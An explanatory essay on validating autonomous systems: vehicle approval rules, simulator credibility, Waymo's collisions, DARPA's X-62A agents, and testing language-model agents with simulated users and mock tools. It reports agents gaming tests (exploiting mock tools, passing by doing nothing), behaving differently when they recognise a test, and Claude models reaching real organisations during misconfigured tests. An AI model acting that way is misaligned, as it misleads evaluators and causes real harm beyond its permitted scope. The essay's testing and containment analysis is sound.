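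Under the credibility rules, the manufacturer chooses the accuracy measures and thresholds for its simulation and has to justify them. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The rules set no fixed accuracy for all simulations, and a single threshold would make little sense, since a simulator can be accurate enough to test lane keeping but too inaccurate to test how glare affects a camera. But the manufacturer has an interest in choosing thresholds that its simulator can meet, so the rules' effectiveness depends heavily on whether the authority has people able to challenge them.

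The manufacturer must validate the toolchain in enough scenarios to ensure that it will perform the same way in others. No set of scenarios can guarantee this, because the toolchain may omit a mechanism, such as motor delay, that matters only in untested scenarios.

The regulation also describes *vehicle-in-the-loop* tests, in which a real car drives on a track or test bed while a computer supplies virtual traffic. The hospital could similarly drive the real robot through an empty hall while its software receives simulated beds and people. The test would include real wheel slip and motor delays, but the sensor readings would still be artificial, so it would not show how the sensors respond to glass doors.

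### After a vehicle is approved

The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay if its system is driving during a collision that injures someone seriously enough to need medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a certain threshold. It has a month to report certain other events, such as driving outside the permitted conditions. Once a year it must show that the vehicle's record on the road, including emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision, is consistent with the safety assessment from before the launch.

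The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks. It must renew this certificate every three years, and if it loses the certificate, the vehicle can lose its approval.

Since 2022, the EU has also let manufacturers register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. This cap limits the harm from a bad approval but slows the collection of evidence. Suppose 1,500 cars each drive 100 km a day, and manually driven cars in the same service seriously injure someone once in 10 million km. To show with 95% confidence that its serious injury rate is lower, the fleet would need to drive 30 million km without a serious injury, which would take 200 days. If manually driven cars kill someone once in 200 million km, showing the same for deaths would take 11 years.

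*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in or entering their path. Testers place an object behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the parking space, and the car must stop for it each time.

That object is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. Because the car can detect this object by definition, testing with it won't reveal that the car misses a crawling child. The authority can ask for additional scenarios, and this would be a good reason to do so.

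### The UN rules due in 2027

In June 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva voted for the first worldwide rules on driverless vehicles. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, they added the same requirements to two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement.

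The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July 2026, and the rules will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The parallel version has existed since 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but each country still has to bring it into its own law.

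These rules put less weight on fixed tests than the EU's. A co-chair of the drafting group explains, in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the delivery robot, one claim might be that it stops in time for any bed that rolls out of a lift. The evidence would include the measured stopping distances, the staged encounters, and the reasons for thinking real beds move no faster than the staged ones.

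A safety case can address situations that no standard test covers. But the manufacturer chooses both the argument and the evidence, and can leave out a hazard it has overlooked. Under the new rules, assessors can run confirmatory tests, and a European Commission proposal on how to interpret the draft would allow virtual ones within the toolchain's scope and capability (summarized on GlobalAutoRegs). If the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, a virtual test could confirm that the software behaves as described but couldn't detect an error in the simulator's physics.

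The simulator's documentation is therefore important. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, requires manufacturers to record the scope and limitations of each toolchain. Elliot London adds in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that they must explain discrepancies between simulated and real results, and that the draft asks for quality in proportion to the risk, without setting a level of realism. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, so he has an interest in presenting simulation as compulsory. The separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance already has an annex on simulation credibility, even though a human driver remains responsible for the car.

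Definitions can also create gaps in the tests. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

### Waymo's procedure and a truck towed at an angle

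Developers make their own decision about readiness in addition to any public approval. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its procedure in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020). The company examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the fleet. Its evidence includes hazard analyses, staged scenarios on closed tracks and in simulation, and simulated deployments of new software. Managers then consider all these results together for a particular place and set of conditions. Because no single score determines the decision, the procedure is hard to cheat, but outsiders also find it hard to check.

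In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across two lanes, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup's orientation didn't match the tow truck's. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet within about a month and recalled the old version in February 2024.

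The tests that the old software passed had not exposed this error. The second collision also shows that cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake, a danger that fleet statistics can hide. If 1 human driver in 100 would misjudge an oddly towed truck, ten drivers who pass it will probably all avoid it, but ten cars with the same software may all hit it. Such a fleet is in effect one driver, so a million safe kilometres are weak evidence of how it will handle situations it has not yet met.

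### Simulator-trained agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test agents that had learned close-range air combat in simulation.

The programme grew out of a contest held entirely in simulators. In August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It often attacked head-on with its gun, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Its wins were no evidence that it could fly safely near a real aircraft.

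Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, for more than 17 hours. The aircraft was real, but the opponents and weapons were simulated, much as in a vehicle-in-the-loop test. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which he considered normal. DARPA's announcement gave no figures for these differences, so it doesn't show how accurate the simulator was.

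In September 2023, the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. They started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and eventually approached the other aircraft nose to nose. The Air Force operated the agents' aircraft, the X-62A, and decided what it could do. It normally requires a technical review and a separate safety review before its flight tests begin, both including people from outside the test team. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

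A safety pilot is a limited safeguard at such speeds. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have met in just over a second had neither turned away. Safety therefore has to depend mainly on the limits on distance and manoeuvres that the team sets before the flight.

DARPA also reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Fast changes let engineers correct the simulator and the agent soon after a problem appears, which is the purpose of a test aircraft. But because the software kept changing, the 21 flights can't be treated as 21 trials of one policy. Even 21 flights of a single policy without a serious failure would be compatible with a serious failure on up to 13% of flights. The hospital's rule that a changed policy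 repeats its tests would have made this programme very slow. The Air Force could relax such a rule because it had a trained pilot in the cockpit and controlled the airspace.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, raised the programme's public profile by flying in the X-62A while agents controlled it. The Air Force has since begun converting ordinary F-16s for similar tests under a project called VENOM. DARPA has also started a programme on combat between aircraft too far apart for the pilots to see each other. Combat at that range depends much more on radar and other sensors, so the simulator will have to reproduce sensor errors as well as flight dynamics.

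### Simulated users and mock tools

A software agent built on a language model may answer customers, change bookings or issue refunds. It acts through *tools*, programs that search a database, send a message or make a payment. Developers often test it with *mock tools*, which imitate the real ones but change only test data, and with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents this way with simulated shoppers and airline passengers, and a program checks whether the agent has left the database in the right state.

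For such an agent, the dynamics include what the customer says next and how each tool responds. A simulated user has written instructions and usually follows them patiently. Real customers forget their order number, change their minds, misunderstand a question or give up. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of simulated user can change a model's score. The researchers trained a language model on real conversations to write like the human rather than the assistant, and had it bring mathematics and programming problems to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of them, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary model played the user. Both users were simulated, so the score with real people could be different again.

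*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench's shopping tasks, using participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also a poorer substitute for some groups of speakers than for others. A company that corrected its simulated score by a fixed amount would therefore still misjudge how well the agent performs on particular tasks and with particular customers.

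Mock tools can leave out delay, just as the corridor simulator did. Suppose a mock refund tool always confirms at once, and the agent learns to repeat any request that gets no reply. If 1% of real refunds go through but are confirmed late, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day will pay about ten customers twice each day. Testing with the mock tool would never reveal this. A mock tool may also allow actions that the real system would block, such as a refund larger than the original payment, and the agent can then pass a test by using them.

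Some developers let a language model imitate the tools as well. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, which lets developers easily search for dangerous behaviour without building a test version of each tool. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in reality. The results are useful for finding problems to investigate, but not for estimating a failure rate.

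The program that scores the test needs the same audit as a robot simulator. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The right response in those tasks was to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged, so the program scored doing nothing the same as a correct refusal.

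Companies can narrow these gaps with real data more easily than robot builders can. They can have staff check the agent's draft replies before sending them, and they can give the mock tools the delays and error messages found in their own logs. But if an agent can recognise a test, it may behave differently during the test than in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence of what it will do after the handover.

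### When a test reaches the real world

All these tests rely on simulated actions staying inside the simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

In Abel and colleagues' protocol, a misconfigured program can let the agent's actions reach the real world before the human has approved anything. The supervisor may not notice, because the history would still look like a record of simulated steps.

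The danger that a simulated action will have real effects is greater for software agents than for robots. A simulated delivery robot has no physical body, so a mistake in the simulator can't make it hit a real object. A software agent may send the same command to a mock tool and a real one, and only network settings, addresses and passwords determine which of them receives it. Tests of dangerous abilities carry the most risk because they let the agent try things that nobody would permit in normal use.

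The team therefore needs to test the boundary before it tests the agent. Someone outside the team can check which systems the test computer can contact, and the agent's accounts should have no rights outside the test environment. A separate program can monitor outgoing traffic and stop the run if anything leaves that environment. The team has to repeat the check whenever the setup changes. If each new setup had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a route open, a company using 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one open route.
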